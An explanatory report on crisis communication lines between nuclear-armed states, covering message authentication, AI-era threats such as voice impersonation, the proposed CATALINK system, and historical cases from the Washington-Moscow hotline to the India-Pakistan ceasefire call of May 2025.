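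The Americans sold the Soviets the computers and fax machines for the 1986 upgrade. They were also to make the key disks for both directions until Soviet engineers could make their own. The receiver on such a link needs a copy of the sender's key anyway, so this was less of a concession than it sounds.

Washington sends a test message every even hour and Moscow sends one every odd hour. The texts avoid politics and are usually poems, stories or passages about nature, music or art. A readable test message shows that the circuit works, that both ends are using the same stretch of key and that somebody is on duty. Under a 1985 presidential directive, a real American message needs the president's explicit approval, and each terminal must follow a two-person procedure so that nobody releases one by mistake. Moscow can't check that these rules were followed, but knowing that a message over this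 link is supposed to have the president's approval gives it some reason to treat the message as authorized.

### Catching a changed message

A one-time tape keeps a message secret but does little to protect it from being changed. If someone on the cable flips the third digit of the encrypted character 11011, the third digit of the decoded character flips too. A forger who correctly guessed part of a message could change that part without the key. An outsider who invented a whole message would produce only gibberish at the other end, so the tape did give some proof of origin. In the published agreements of 1963, 1971 and 1984, the two governments specified encryption but no separate check for changes.

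A one-time authentication tag provides that check. It is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. This example uses much smaller numbers than a real system would.

1. A and B share two secret numbers between 0 and 100, in this case 17 and 58.
2. A wants to send the message 23. It multiplies the message by the first key and adds the second, which gives 23 × 17 + 58 = 449.
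3. A divides 449 by 101 and keeps the remainder, 45. (Mathematicians call this working modulo 101.) The remainder is the tag.
4. A sends 23 and 45. B does the same calculation with its own copy of the keys and accepts the message only if it also gets 45.

Suppose a forger intercepts the message and wants to change 23 to 24. He needs the tag that B will calculate for 24, which is 62, but he doesn't know the keys. He does know that they turn 23 into 45, so he can try to work backwards. The keys could be 0 and 45, 1 and 22, or 2 and 100. There are 101 such pairs, one for each possible first key, and the message and tag give him no reason to prefer any of them.

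Each pair also gives a different tag for 24. The three pairs above give 45, 46 and 47, and the rest cover every other number from 0 to 100. The forger therefore has one chance in 101 of picking the right tag. A faster computer wouldn't help, because what he has seen doesn't reveal which tag is right. With a 39-digit prime number in place of 101, his chance falls below one in 10³⁸.

The keys must be random, and A and B must use each pair only once. If A used 17 and 58 again to send 24, the forger would see the tags 45 and 62. Their difference is 17, the first key, and he could then calculate the second. Using a new pair each time also stops him from resending an old message, because B will have crossed those keys off its list.

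The drawback is that A and B need a large supply of secret numbers, delivered in advance and kept in the same order at both ends. Embassy couriers could manage this for two governments that sent short texts. It would be far harder for a network with many members and heavy traffic.

### Signatures, and what the December 2026 discoveries may affect

B can check A's tag only because it has the same keys, so B could also have made the tag itself. This doesn't weaken B's own check, since B knows which messages it wrote. But B can't use the tag to prove to a third government that A sent the message.

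A public-key signature solves this problem. A signs with a key it keeps private and publishes another key that anyone can use to check the signature. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest such systems, A publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the message 4, A multiplies seven 4s together, divides the result by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check this by multiplying three 16s together and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

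A forger could break the toy version in seconds by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and using the factors to calculate the secret 7. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, and they are safe only as long as nobody can find the factors in a reasonable time. The one-time tag doesn't depend on that assumption, because its security can be shown by counting the possible keys.

This difference became more important in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

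Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement, the agency and two others said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The technology chief of Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use, but he wouldn't name them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

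The most specific public hint comes from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had received a briefing. In remarks quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), he told people to assume that the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for public-key systems. His remarks don't show whether the discoveries affect any crisis line, because that depends on which algorithms a line uses and what it uses them for, and governments rarely publish either.

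The discoveries can't weaken a properly used one-time tape or tag, because neither relies on a problem being hard to solve. But a spy can still steal the keys, or a faulty generator can make them predictable.

Governments that use public-key systems can switch to post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their findings don't affect these standards. But separate research by Anthropic slightly reduced the company's long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of them, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic found no practical way to break them. A crisis line may have to last for decades, which is an argument for making its cryptography easy to replace, or for using one-time keys where the messages are short enough.

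A forged message is useful to an attacker only if he can produce it in time to influence a decision, so replacing a line's signature system before a crisis removes most of the danger of forgery. Changing the line's encryption, however, does not protect messages that spies have already recorded, which they can read years later when they have better methods.

### Cut cables, jamming and blackouts

*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes four kinds of failure. A message may never arrive, in which case authentication is useless. Someone may use AI to impersonate a sender. There may be no agreed rules for using the line, or a party may deliberately use it to threaten or delay.

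Accidents caused the best-known breaks in the Washington-Moscow cable. A Danish bulldozer operator cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. According to a history in IEEE-USA InSight, frequent testing and the backup radio circuit kept these breaks from causing a crisis. The satellite station in Maryland that now serves the link was designed to be available more than 99.97% of the time, or all but about three hours a year.

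An attacker can choose those three hours, for example by jamming the line, which means transmitting noise on the receiver's frequencies so that it can't pick out the real signal. The Nautilus Institute's workshop report *Last Chance* (2020) warns that commercial wireless and satellite networks are easy to jam because they use narrow, well-known frequency bands. Anti-satellite weapons and cyber attacks could also break the connection. In the same report, Paul Bracken of Yale University argues that armed forces plan to attack enemy communications without considering how this might escalate a war. A commander trying to disrupt B's forces might disable the link that B's leader needs to discuss a ceasefire.

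Steins worries most about an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. Nuclear explosions can produce one, and he reports that several states now have non-nuclear weapons that can too. He proposes a mesh network, in which each station can pass messages to several others, so messages can bypass a failed station. The stations would be shielded against a pulse and would work without the internet or satellite navigation. Steins acknowledges that such a network would be expensive and that rivals might see it as escalatory. Building communications that can survive a nuclear exchange could look like preparation for nuclear war.

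Silence on the line can also mislead the receiver. If B hears nothing after the strike, A may have chosen not to speak, or someone may have cut the cable. Regular tests help B tell which happened. If a test message arrived 20 minutes ago and A's operators still answer on the chat channel, A's leader is probably choosing to stay silent. If the tests stopped at the moment of the attack, B can infer much less about A's intentions from the silence.

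### Terminals, voices and faces

An attacker who controls A's terminal doesn't need to break any cipher, because the terminal will add a valid tag to whatever he types. B's staff have copies of A's keys, so a disloyal officer at B's terminal could forge a message from A and show it to B's leader. Two-person procedures help against both dangers, as does confirming the message through a second channel, such as a call from B's ambassador to A's foreign ministry.

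Leaders and their advisers often use much less secure devices. *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) reports that diplomats and technical experts from several nuclear-armed states discussed back channels that run over WhatsApp and Signal at a 2023 workshop in London. They were especially concerned about the personal phones at each end. These apps encrypt messages well, but the people using them often recognise each other only by a name, a photograph or a voice.

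In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used Signal with a display name that resembled an official e-mail address, and left voice messages for at least two of the targets. The State Department described the case in a cable to its diplomats, which the Washington Post reported in July 2025. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

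Signal's encryption did not hinder the impostor, because it would have protected a conversation with him as well as one with Rubio. The ministers had no way to confirm that the account was Rubio's. On a dedicated government line, the impostor would also have needed a key or a terminal, which a cloned voice would not have given him. The Washington-Moscow crisis link carries only written messages. The two presidents also have a separate voice link for routine calls, which their staffs usually schedule in advance.

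A fake is therefore more likely to reach a leader by another route. A video might appear online in which A's leader seems to announce a second strike, while a caller with a familiar voice urges B's defence minister to respond. B could then use the crisis line to ask whether the video or the call is real. As faked voices improve, a line that doesn't depend on recognising anyone becomes more useful.

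Steins proposes adding biometric checks, in which a terminal scans the sender's body before transmitting a message. He rates iris scans highest for security and lowest for risk of misuse. Fingerprints come next, and he thinks rival states would find them easier to adopt. He rates voiceprints worst for misuse, which makes sense because AI can already copy voices. These ratings are his own judgments, not test results.

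An iris scan would make it harder for an aide or an intruder to use A's terminal. But B would receive only a signal from A's machine that the scan matched, and an attacker who controlled the machine could send the same signal. B could ask for the scan itself, but few leaders would give that to a rival government. A scan also can't show whether the leader is acting freely.

Steins suggests combining the scan with agreed codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected". The codes would reduce translation errors, and the two governments could adopt them without biometrics.

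One of his examples also shows how hard it is to identify AI fakes after the event. In 2022, pranksters posing as the mayor of Kyiv fooled several European mayors in video calls. German journalists later found evidence that the pranksters had re-edited footage of a real interview instead of generating a face with AI. A check that looked only for signs of AI might have missed this.

### When the message is genuine

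Steins describes two diplomatic scenarios in which communication fails even though the message is authentic or the line is available. One concerns the line that American and Russian forces used in Syria to stay out of each other's way. Steins reports that Russian officers began using it for ambiguous threats, which made each side doubt what the other said. The Russians eventually warned the Americans to leave a position before an attack, and the Americans replied that they were staying. The Russian side misread the reply and attacked, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded. Better encryption would not have prevented this, because both sides knew who was speaking.

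Steins proposes voluntary rules, drafted by a neutral group of nuclear and non-nuclear states. Governments would promise to answer at any hour, avoid escalatory messages and follow agreed authentication procedures. He expects slow progress because the governments distrust each other. The rule about answering would be the most useful, since a rival could easily see whether a state had kept it. A ban on escalatory messages is harder to apply because a threat, such as a warning to leave a position before an attack, may also save the people there.

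In Steins's other diplomatic scenario, a government uses a crisis line to threaten or stall. His main example is a Chinese working paper on nuclear risk reduction, which supports better communication only once broader security conditions improve. He argues that this lets Beijing postpone talks while keeping its intentions unclear. The working paper is better evidence that China is reluctant to build new lines than that it misuses existing ones, but the effect in a crisis could be similar.

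For this he recommends confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make a state's conduct easier to interpret. Governments could use their lines for regular exercises and routine notices of events such as missile tests, so that officials know their counterparts and the procedures before a crisis. The notices might, however, reveal sensitive military activity. These measures would help states that are willing to talk but out of practice, though they would do less to change a government that benefits from keeping its rival uncertain.

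### CATALINK, a proposed line for all nuclear-armed states

CATALINK, which would supplement existing lines, is meant to solve many of the technical problems at once. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, proposed it at a Stanford University workshop in 2019. In a podcast published by the Nautilus Institute, Grosse (2020) said he wanted a system that could resist powerful attackers but was simple enough for sceptical rivals to inspect and adopt.

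The design has three parts. The Puck is a small, very basic computer on which a leader writes and encrypts a short text. The Broker is the interface that chooses a route for the text, which would normally travel over the internet, satellites or cables. The Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS) is a mesh network that takes over when those connections fail.

The 1963 link kept all its secrets in the keys, so neither side had to trust the other's machines. CATALINK takes this further by publishing the whole design, including the software and the processor. Each government would build its own Pucks from parts it trusts. The proposed core of the operating system has been mathematically proven to meet its specification, which reduces the risk of hidden errors but can't rule out a corrupt parts supplier.

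Two governments would have to exchange secret keys in person before they could communicate over CATALINK. Both would hold the same keys, as in the one-time tag example, instead of relying on public-key methods. Grosse's team chose this approach in 2020 because of concerns about quantum computers, and it should also protect CATALINK from any weakness later found only in public-key systems.

CATALINK, however, would rely on short keys rather than one-time keys. A standard cipher would stretch each key to cover many messages, so the system would still depend on that cipher being strong. Each sender could choose its own cipher, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which is used worldwide. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an improved AI-assisted attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES. The attack doesn't affect full AES, but it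 is a reason to keep the choice of cipher open.

Nautilus Institute suggests confirming the operator's identity with a password and a physical security key. Governments would also agree on distress codes that an operator could use to warn the other side that someone had compromised the system. The sender would get a read receipt only after the recipient's device, called a Puck, had decrypted the message.

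ROCCS would run all the time, perhaps through radios on ships. Constant encrypted traffic would hide when leaders were talking, because an observer would see no increase. Constant use would also reveal faults that might go unnoticed in emergency equipment kept in storage.

Even under good conditions, it would take about ten minutes to start the Puck, write and send a message, and have the other side decrypt, translate and read it. A president facing incoming missiles might not have that long. Governments could save time by preparing and translating common messages in advance. Even so, CATALINK seems better suited to a crisis that unfolds over hours, or to stopping a war that has already begun.

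As of 2026, CATALINK remains a proposal with some working code. Switzerland and Germany support it, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* invites more governments to join. The prototype in n2vi's *hotline*, the project's public code repository, has exchanged a few messages but is "still a long way from a product". In 2020, the project's planners estimated $10 million to $12 million for a first Puck and about $20 million for two years' work on the network. That is very little compared with spending on nuclear forces, so cost isn't the main obstacle.

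Persuading rivals to take part is the harder problem. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and every pair that wanted to talk would first have to meet and exchange keys. The governments with the worst relations most need a new line but may be the least willing to meet. They would also have to maintain ROCCS together.

Wehsener and Mishra report that some participants in the 2023 workshop were concerned that certain states may see an advantage in danger and uncertainty, and so may not want a better line. Others wanted to update existing lines first, such as the one between the foreign secretaries of India and Pakistan. This looks quicker for pairs of states that already have a line, since their governments have agreed on who answers it, but it doesn't help pairs without one.

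Some participants also thought CATALINK might be more useful to military commanders than to leaders. The designers want to restrict it to heads of government and their official successors, because any doubt about who speaks for a country would defeat its purpose, and they think nuclear-armed states would refuse to exchange keys on other terms. This restriction would give B good reason to believe that the message had A's full authority. But A's leader would first have to learn what the program had done, because the officers who already knew would have no Puck and couldn't send the message themselves.

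## Crisis lines used, refused and missing since 1962

In October 1962, when American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had no crisis line. They bargained through embassies and go-betweens, and their letters took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that embassy staff handed their telegrams for Moscow to a Western Union messenger and could only pray he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, recount that on 27 October Khrushchev stopped relying on diplomats and had Radio Moscow broadcast his reply to Kennedy.

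A broadcast from the state radio station was fast and its origin was clear, but the whole world could hear it. Messages were also hard to interpret. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes Kennedy's advisers receiving contradictory letters from Khrushchev and guessing at what Moscow wanted. Khrushchev had also falsely promised not to put missiles in Cuba, and Simon and Simon argue that this deception undermined trust in every existing channel between the two leaders. A new line would start without that history, though either side could still lie over it.

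### The Washington-Moscow link in three wars

The new link carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that day. War had broken out between Israel, which Washington supported, and Arab states that Moscow supported, and the message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Soviet side asked more than once, before starting, when President Lyndon Johnson would be at the machine. The Soviet operators knew which terminal they had reached, but Kosygin wanted to know that the president himself endorsed the answers.

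Johnson and Kosygin had little reason to trust each other. The United States had bombed North Vietnam in 1965 while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi. Over six days in 1967, the two men exchanged 19 messages by Simon and Simon's count, or 20 by Miller's.

The equipment was much faster than the people using it. On 6 June, a message from Kosygin reached the American terminal at 6:10 p.m. Johnson met his advisers and approved a reply at 7:45, and his operators transmitted it at 8:23. The reply took five minutes to reach Moscow, according to the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. In the eight hours since Johnson's previous message, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations had agreed to a simple ceasefire. By Thompson's account, Kosygin now wanted to get away from it.

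On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Washington, which at first thought Egypt was probably responsible, prepared to defend the ship. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and said the American forces heading for the scene were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators the next day that the government had used the line "for the purpose for which it was invented", according to the transcript in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

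This is a close precedent for the message that A wants to send to B. Moscow also had some means of checking what Johnson told it. Two days before the attack on the Liberty, he had denied Egyptian claims that American forces were fighting alongside Israel, and had suggested that Kosygin check the position of the US fleet. Kosygin later rejected the claims in a meeting with Egypt's ambassador. According to Simon and Simon, he explained that Soviet intelligence had seen nothing unusual and that Johnson had personally assured him. The record doesn't show how far Kosygin would have trusted the assurance without the intelligence.

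Israel kept fighting despite several UN ceasefire resolutions, and on 10 June Kosygin threatened that unless the war stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take action that might lead to a clash and a "grave catastrophe". According to the U.S. State Department, Soviet operators transmitted the message at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, and Johnson had a rough translation by 9:05. CIA head Richard Helms recalled that people in the White House Situation Room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*.

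Miller concludes that the line made the crisis worse at that moment, because Johnson responded by ordering American warships towards the Syrian coast. Simon and Simon put more weight on Johnson's calm wording. He said he was pressing Israel to stop, and asked for help reaching the Syrian government because Syria had expelled his diplomats. Kosygin agreed to help and made no further threats. But by then Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway, so it is hard to say how much the messages contributed.

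In December 1971, the United States used the hotline to put pressure on Moscow. India, which had Soviet support, was defeating Pakistan in the east, and President Richard Nixon feared that India would attack West Pakistan next. *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, a warning sent on 12 December at 11:30 a.m., ended with the words "time is of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, admitted in a memoir excerpted in Time that the hotline was slower than the Soviet embassy's communications. He valued the impression it made, and Miller quotes him as saying that the aim was "to keep up the pressure".

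The Soviet reply arrived some 17 hours later, at 5 a.m. the next day. In the U.S. State Department's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon* (1971), Moscow said only that it was clarifying the circumstances in India and would report back. The war ended within days. Kissinger credited American pressure on Moscow with saving West Pakistan, but most other accounts are much more critical of how the administration handled the war. Washington described the exchange to Beijing on 17 December in the U.S. State Department's *Message From the Government of the United States* (1971), so it was less private than Moscow may have assumed.

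When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, already had a good working relationship. According to Simon and Simon, they exchanged 30 messages that month, 22 of them through ordinary diplomatic channels, which were faster. Brezhnev turned to the hotline on 23 October because Israel had ignored a ceasefire that he and Nixon had just arranged. Nixon promised to make Israel comply, and the two sides exchanged five hotline messages that day.

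The most dangerous part of the crisis came between the two leaders' uses of the hotline. On 24 October, while fighting continued, Moscow threatened to send troops on its own. Washington raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of its five levels of readiness, and Brezhnev waited eight hours for Nixon's answer. Neither leader used the hotline again until late on 26 October, when Brezhnev wrote that the alert had surprised him. Nixon replied twice within hours, and his second message reported that supplies had reached an Egyptian army that Israel had surrounded. By then the ceasefire was mostly holding. The hotline helped settle the rest of the crisis, but neither side had used it to explain the alert.

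Simon and Simon think the hotline is valuable mainly because of what using it means. A leader who chooses it acts as if the other leader could be trusted, and invites the other to do the same. This would explain why leaders kept using a slow link when they had faster ones, and why Kosygin's tone softened once he was on it. But Nixon's 1971 message shows that a leader can also choose the line to make a threat more impressive. Simon and Simon acknowledge that both their cases ended well and that few Soviet documents are available. If the line does have a special meaning, careless use can weaken that meaning. In a later article on Jimmy Carter's presidency, they argue that Carter repeatedly broke the line's unwritten rules and that Brezhnev eventually responded in kind.

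### Calls that China did not answer

The leaders of the United States and China have had a phone link since 1998, and their militaries agreed on one in 2008. Freeman and McFarland describe most of the incidents below in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). The number of calls in 2001 comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, and the account of the 2009 incident comes from an Associated Press report in The Standard.

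| Year | Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NATO accidentally bombs China's embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and a US surveillance plane collide | President Bush tries 12 times to reach Jiang; the US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | Bush can't get through; the ministry answers the ambassador after 12 hours |
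| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | The Pentagon calls on the military line | Nobody answers; officials talk about 24 hours later |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | The US side asks for it back by radio | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley calls on the military line | His counterpart takes the call |
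| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin calls on the military line | The defence minister refuses the call |

In 2001, a damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days, until the American ambassador delivered a letter of regret. The delay did little military harm because the plane was on the ground and the crew were alive. A day's silence would have mattered more if the two sides had been exchanging fire or a program had been spreading through a network.

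The balloon is a less clear example of a missed opportunity than it may seem. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that a quick call could have solved the problem. American diplomats asked Beijing about the balloon as it drifted across the country. Beijing stayed silent at first and then shared information slowly, apparently because it didn't think the balloon was a big issue. A prompt answer might have helped. Austin called only after the US had destroyed the balloon, too late to affect that decision. China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

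### Why Beijing often stays silent

Chinese officials wait for the top leadership, as Freeman points out, and she and McFarland explain that information moves down the Chinese system much more readily than up. An officer who spoke to a foreign government on his own initiative could also face accusations of foreign influence. American commanders may have more freedom to make decisions as they talk. An Associated Press article in Fortune (2023) makes a similar comparison and adds that the Chinese system leaves no room for rival generals to talk in real time on their own authority. Austin may therefore have been asking for a kind of conversation his counterpart could not have.

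Chinese leaders also object to the purpose of such lines. The United States regularly sends ships and aircraft close to China, and Beijing wants it to stop. In Beijing's view, a hotline encourages these operations by making them safer, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Beijing also suspects that Washington wants a way to talk itself out of trouble after provoking an incident. Theory could not settle whether hotlines make states bolder, but the Chinese government is acting on the concern that they do.

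Freeman and McFarland give several other reasons. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call would give some of that up. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China can't safely be as open as the United States because it is militarily weaker, whereas the Soviet Union was roughly America's equal. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Chinese officials also tend to see the lines as a distraction from the political causes of the tension.

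If the chain of command were the whole problem, Milley's 2020 call should have failed too. He got through when Beijing feared an American attack and wanted to hear that none was coming. In 2023 China had no such fear, and it had a grievance to express. This suggests that Beijing is more likely to answer in the most dangerous cases, such as when it thinks a machine's action might be the start of a war. But the 2020 call is a single example, and both sides had more than minutes to prepare for it, because participants in unofficial talks had already passed China's concerns to the Pentagon.

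One reply to the seatbelt argument is that unanswered calls haven't made the United States hold back. Its ships and aircraft have continued to operate near China through more than two decades of unreliable contact. Refusing calls may still serve Beijing as a protest, but it leaves both countries without a reliable way to talk if something goes wrong.

Others think Washington should expect less from the lines. Pacific Forum (2022), an American research institute, warned that another hotline would create false hope of resolving disputes faster in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland would keep negotiating over the lines because the talks help with routine contact and with repairing relations after a crisis. They would also strengthen channels that China is less likely to suspend, such as low-profile meetings between officials and talks between retired officers. They point to the 1950s, when the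 American and Chinese governments held regular talks without recognising each other. Those talks may have been little more than organised arguments, but Freeman and McFarland report that they are credited with lowering the risk of war more than once.

Their most practical suggestion comes from Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge review of crisis lines. He favours a text-only link on which an official could acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer could then confirm that B had received A's explanation without committing B to anything. This would reduce the danger to the officer, though his superiors would still have to permit the acknowledgement in advance.

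Tianjiao Jiang's proposed military line for AI incidents, which Reuters reported in September 2026, would run into the same problem. One of the proposed messages is that an unusual AI operation is "still under investigation". This is easier to authorise in advance than an explanation or an apology, because sending it concedes nothing. It may also be all that A's officers can truthfully say in the first hour.

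Contact between the United States and China has improved recently. American and Chinese officers discussed additional crisis channels in Washington in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). But China has often negotiated over such lines after one crisis and then not answered them in the next, so meetings in a calm period are weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

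### Lines cut as a protest: the two Koreas

North and South Korea have had direct lines since 1971. When the lines are working, officials at both ends normally speak every day. Miller notes that the two governments have used them for both routine business and political talks.

The North stopped answering in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and did not resume until January 2018. During that time, officers at the border sometimes had to pass messages by megaphone. The North cut the lines again in June 2020 over leaflets that activists in the South had sent across the border, and a week later it blew up the two countries' liaison office. It restored contact in July 2021, broke it off two weeks later over military exercises, and restored it that October. In April 2023 it stopped answering again and was still silent in 2025.

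Daily calls let a government protest by not answering. If two governments speak every morning, each notices within minutes when the other misses a call. Cutting the line is also easy to reverse and does no immediate harm, which may be why North Korea has done it so often. The danger comes later, if a patrol boat strays or a missile goes off course while nobody is answering. Frequent tests and routine calls keep the staff in practice, as they do between Washington and Moscow, but they don't stop a government from using the line itself as leverage.

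### India, Pakistan and the call of May 2025

India and Pakistan have had a line between their directors of military operations since 1971. Walker and Facini (2022) report in *Atlas of Crisis Communications* that it was long noisy and unreliable but has apparently been moved to fibre-optic cable. The countries' prime ministers have also had a link, on and off. In the 2019 crisis, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, did not take a call from his Pakistani counterpart. *Global Nuclear (Back-Up) Hotline* (2021) attributes this mainly to domestic politics. Answering would have been awkward with voters who wanted him to be tough, even if the conversation had stayed private.

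In May 2025, the military line carried the call that ended four days of fighting between India and Pakistan with missiles, drones and artillery. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April, and India, which blamed Pakistan, launched air strikes on 7 May. On 10 May at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, Pakistan's director of military operations, Kashif Abdullah, spoke to his Indian counterpart, Rajiv Ghai. They agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

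The governments involved disagree about what the call achieved. Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before India did, and said the United States had mediated it overnight. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he and the vice president had spent two days talking to leaders on both sides. Pakistan thanked Trump and later nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. That June, Modi told Trump that the two militaries had settled the matter directly, at Pakistan's request and without mediation. Pakistan's military denied having asked for a ceasefire.

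Both sides have reasons for their accounts. India has long rejected outside involvement in its disputes with Pakistan, while Pakistan welcomes it. American mediation would also have precedents. Miller describes how the United States helped calm crises between the two countries in 1999 and 2002.

Ghai said he had already tried to reach Abdullah on 7 May to explain the strikes, and that Pakistan had turned him down and warned of a severe response. Pakistan's military spokesman also described an Indian approach then, although he called it a request for a ceasefire and said Pakistan had refused to talk until it had retaliated. The same line therefore joined the same two offices on both days, but in between Pakistan had hit back, the fighting had become more dangerous, and foreign governments had pressed both sides to stop.

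The call probably did not persuade either government to stop, but it let the two officers set one time for both armies and send the order down their own chains of command. Each also heard the commitment from the person whose forces would have to keep it. Rubio, as a mediator, could get both governments to agree in principle, but he could not easily do the same because he commanded neither army.

### Which nuclear-armed states have a line

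Walker and Facini found public evidence that ten of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states had a crisis line, and one of those lines has since gone silent. The table below combines their survey with Miller's list and uses Miller's dates where the two disagree. Governments say little about the condition of their lines, so several entries rely on evidence from before 2026.

| Pair | Leader line | Military line | Notification or other line | Condition (2026 unless dated) |
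|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia | 1963 | Ukraine war line, 2022 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers; cyber and space lines | Russia says it remains committed to crisis communication and launch notices; treaty traffic has ended |
| US–China | 1998 | Telephone, 2008; video, 2015 | Cyber and space lines | Talks on crisis channels in November; AI incident channel agreed; poor record of answering |
| US–India | 2015 | None listed | Line between national security advisers | 2022: listed |
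| US–UK | Probably several | Probably several | None listed | 2022: very likely in place, with few public details |
| Russia–UK | 1967 | None listed | None listed | 2022: listed |
| Russia–France | 1966 | None listed | None listed | 2022: listed |
| Russia–China | 1998 | Defence ministries, 2008 | None listed | 2022: military line reportedly used |
| India–Pakistan | 1997 | Directors of military operations, 1971 | Foreign ministries, 2004 | Military line used in May 2025; 2022: leader line unclear, ministry line probably disused |
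| India–China | Agreed 2010 | Several between border commanders | Foreign ministers, 2021 | 2020: leader line apparently still pending |
| Russia–Israel | None listed | Syria line, 2015 | None listed | 2022: contact had effectively ceased |

Allies such as France and Britain have plenty of other ways to talk, so the gaps between them matter little. The gaps for North Korea and Pakistan are more worrying. The survey shows no line between North Korea and any other nuclear-armed state, and Pakistan's only listed line is with India. In 2018, Trump said he had given his direct phone number to North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Miller points out that such an arrangement has none of the protections of a formal hotline and would probably be unreliable in a crisis.

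A listed line may also be of little use, and the US-China row is the clearest example. By contrast, the India-Pakistan line that worked in 2025 was the pair's oldest and simplest, though the line set up specifically for nuclear misunderstandings is probably out of use.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Published research is far from establishing whether pairs of states with a working line fight less than similar pairs without one. Simon and Simon describe the literature on hotlines as scant and mostly made up of descriptions and recommendations. Ruhl's review also found little data and no wargame that tested the effect of having a line.

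A simple comparison would mislead anyway. Two governments that want to avoid war are more likely both to set up a line and to settle their crises peacefully, so the line could appear to have achieved what their caution did. The bias can also run the other way. Governments often build lines after a frightening crisis, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, so lines are common between the states most likely to have another one. This could make hotlines appear to cause crises.

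Secrecy distorts the record further. Washington and Moscow have never published an official list of each use of their line. Historians know the 1967 exchange well because the messages are declassified, but they know much less about how Soviet leaders received them. Most accounts of unanswered calls between the United States and China come from the Americans who made them. Successful calls can stay hidden longer, because both sides may prefer to keep them quiet. Milley's 2020 call became public only in 2021, through a book by two journalists. A government that used a line to mislead its rival would have even less reason to admit it.

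No case shows what would have happened without the line. Johnson and Kosygin might have managed through their ambassadors in 1967, and India and Pakistan might have agreed on a time for their ceasefire through Washington. The 7 May attempt comes closest to a comparison because it used the same line with a different result, but it shows only that having a line is not enough.

The cases are also a limited guide to crises involving AI. In the accounts above, officials usually knew who was calling and argued over whether to answer or what to believe. None of the accounts describes a forged message on a crisis line. We can therefore learn a good deal from them about credibility, but very little about how leaders would behave if they doubted that a message was authentic.

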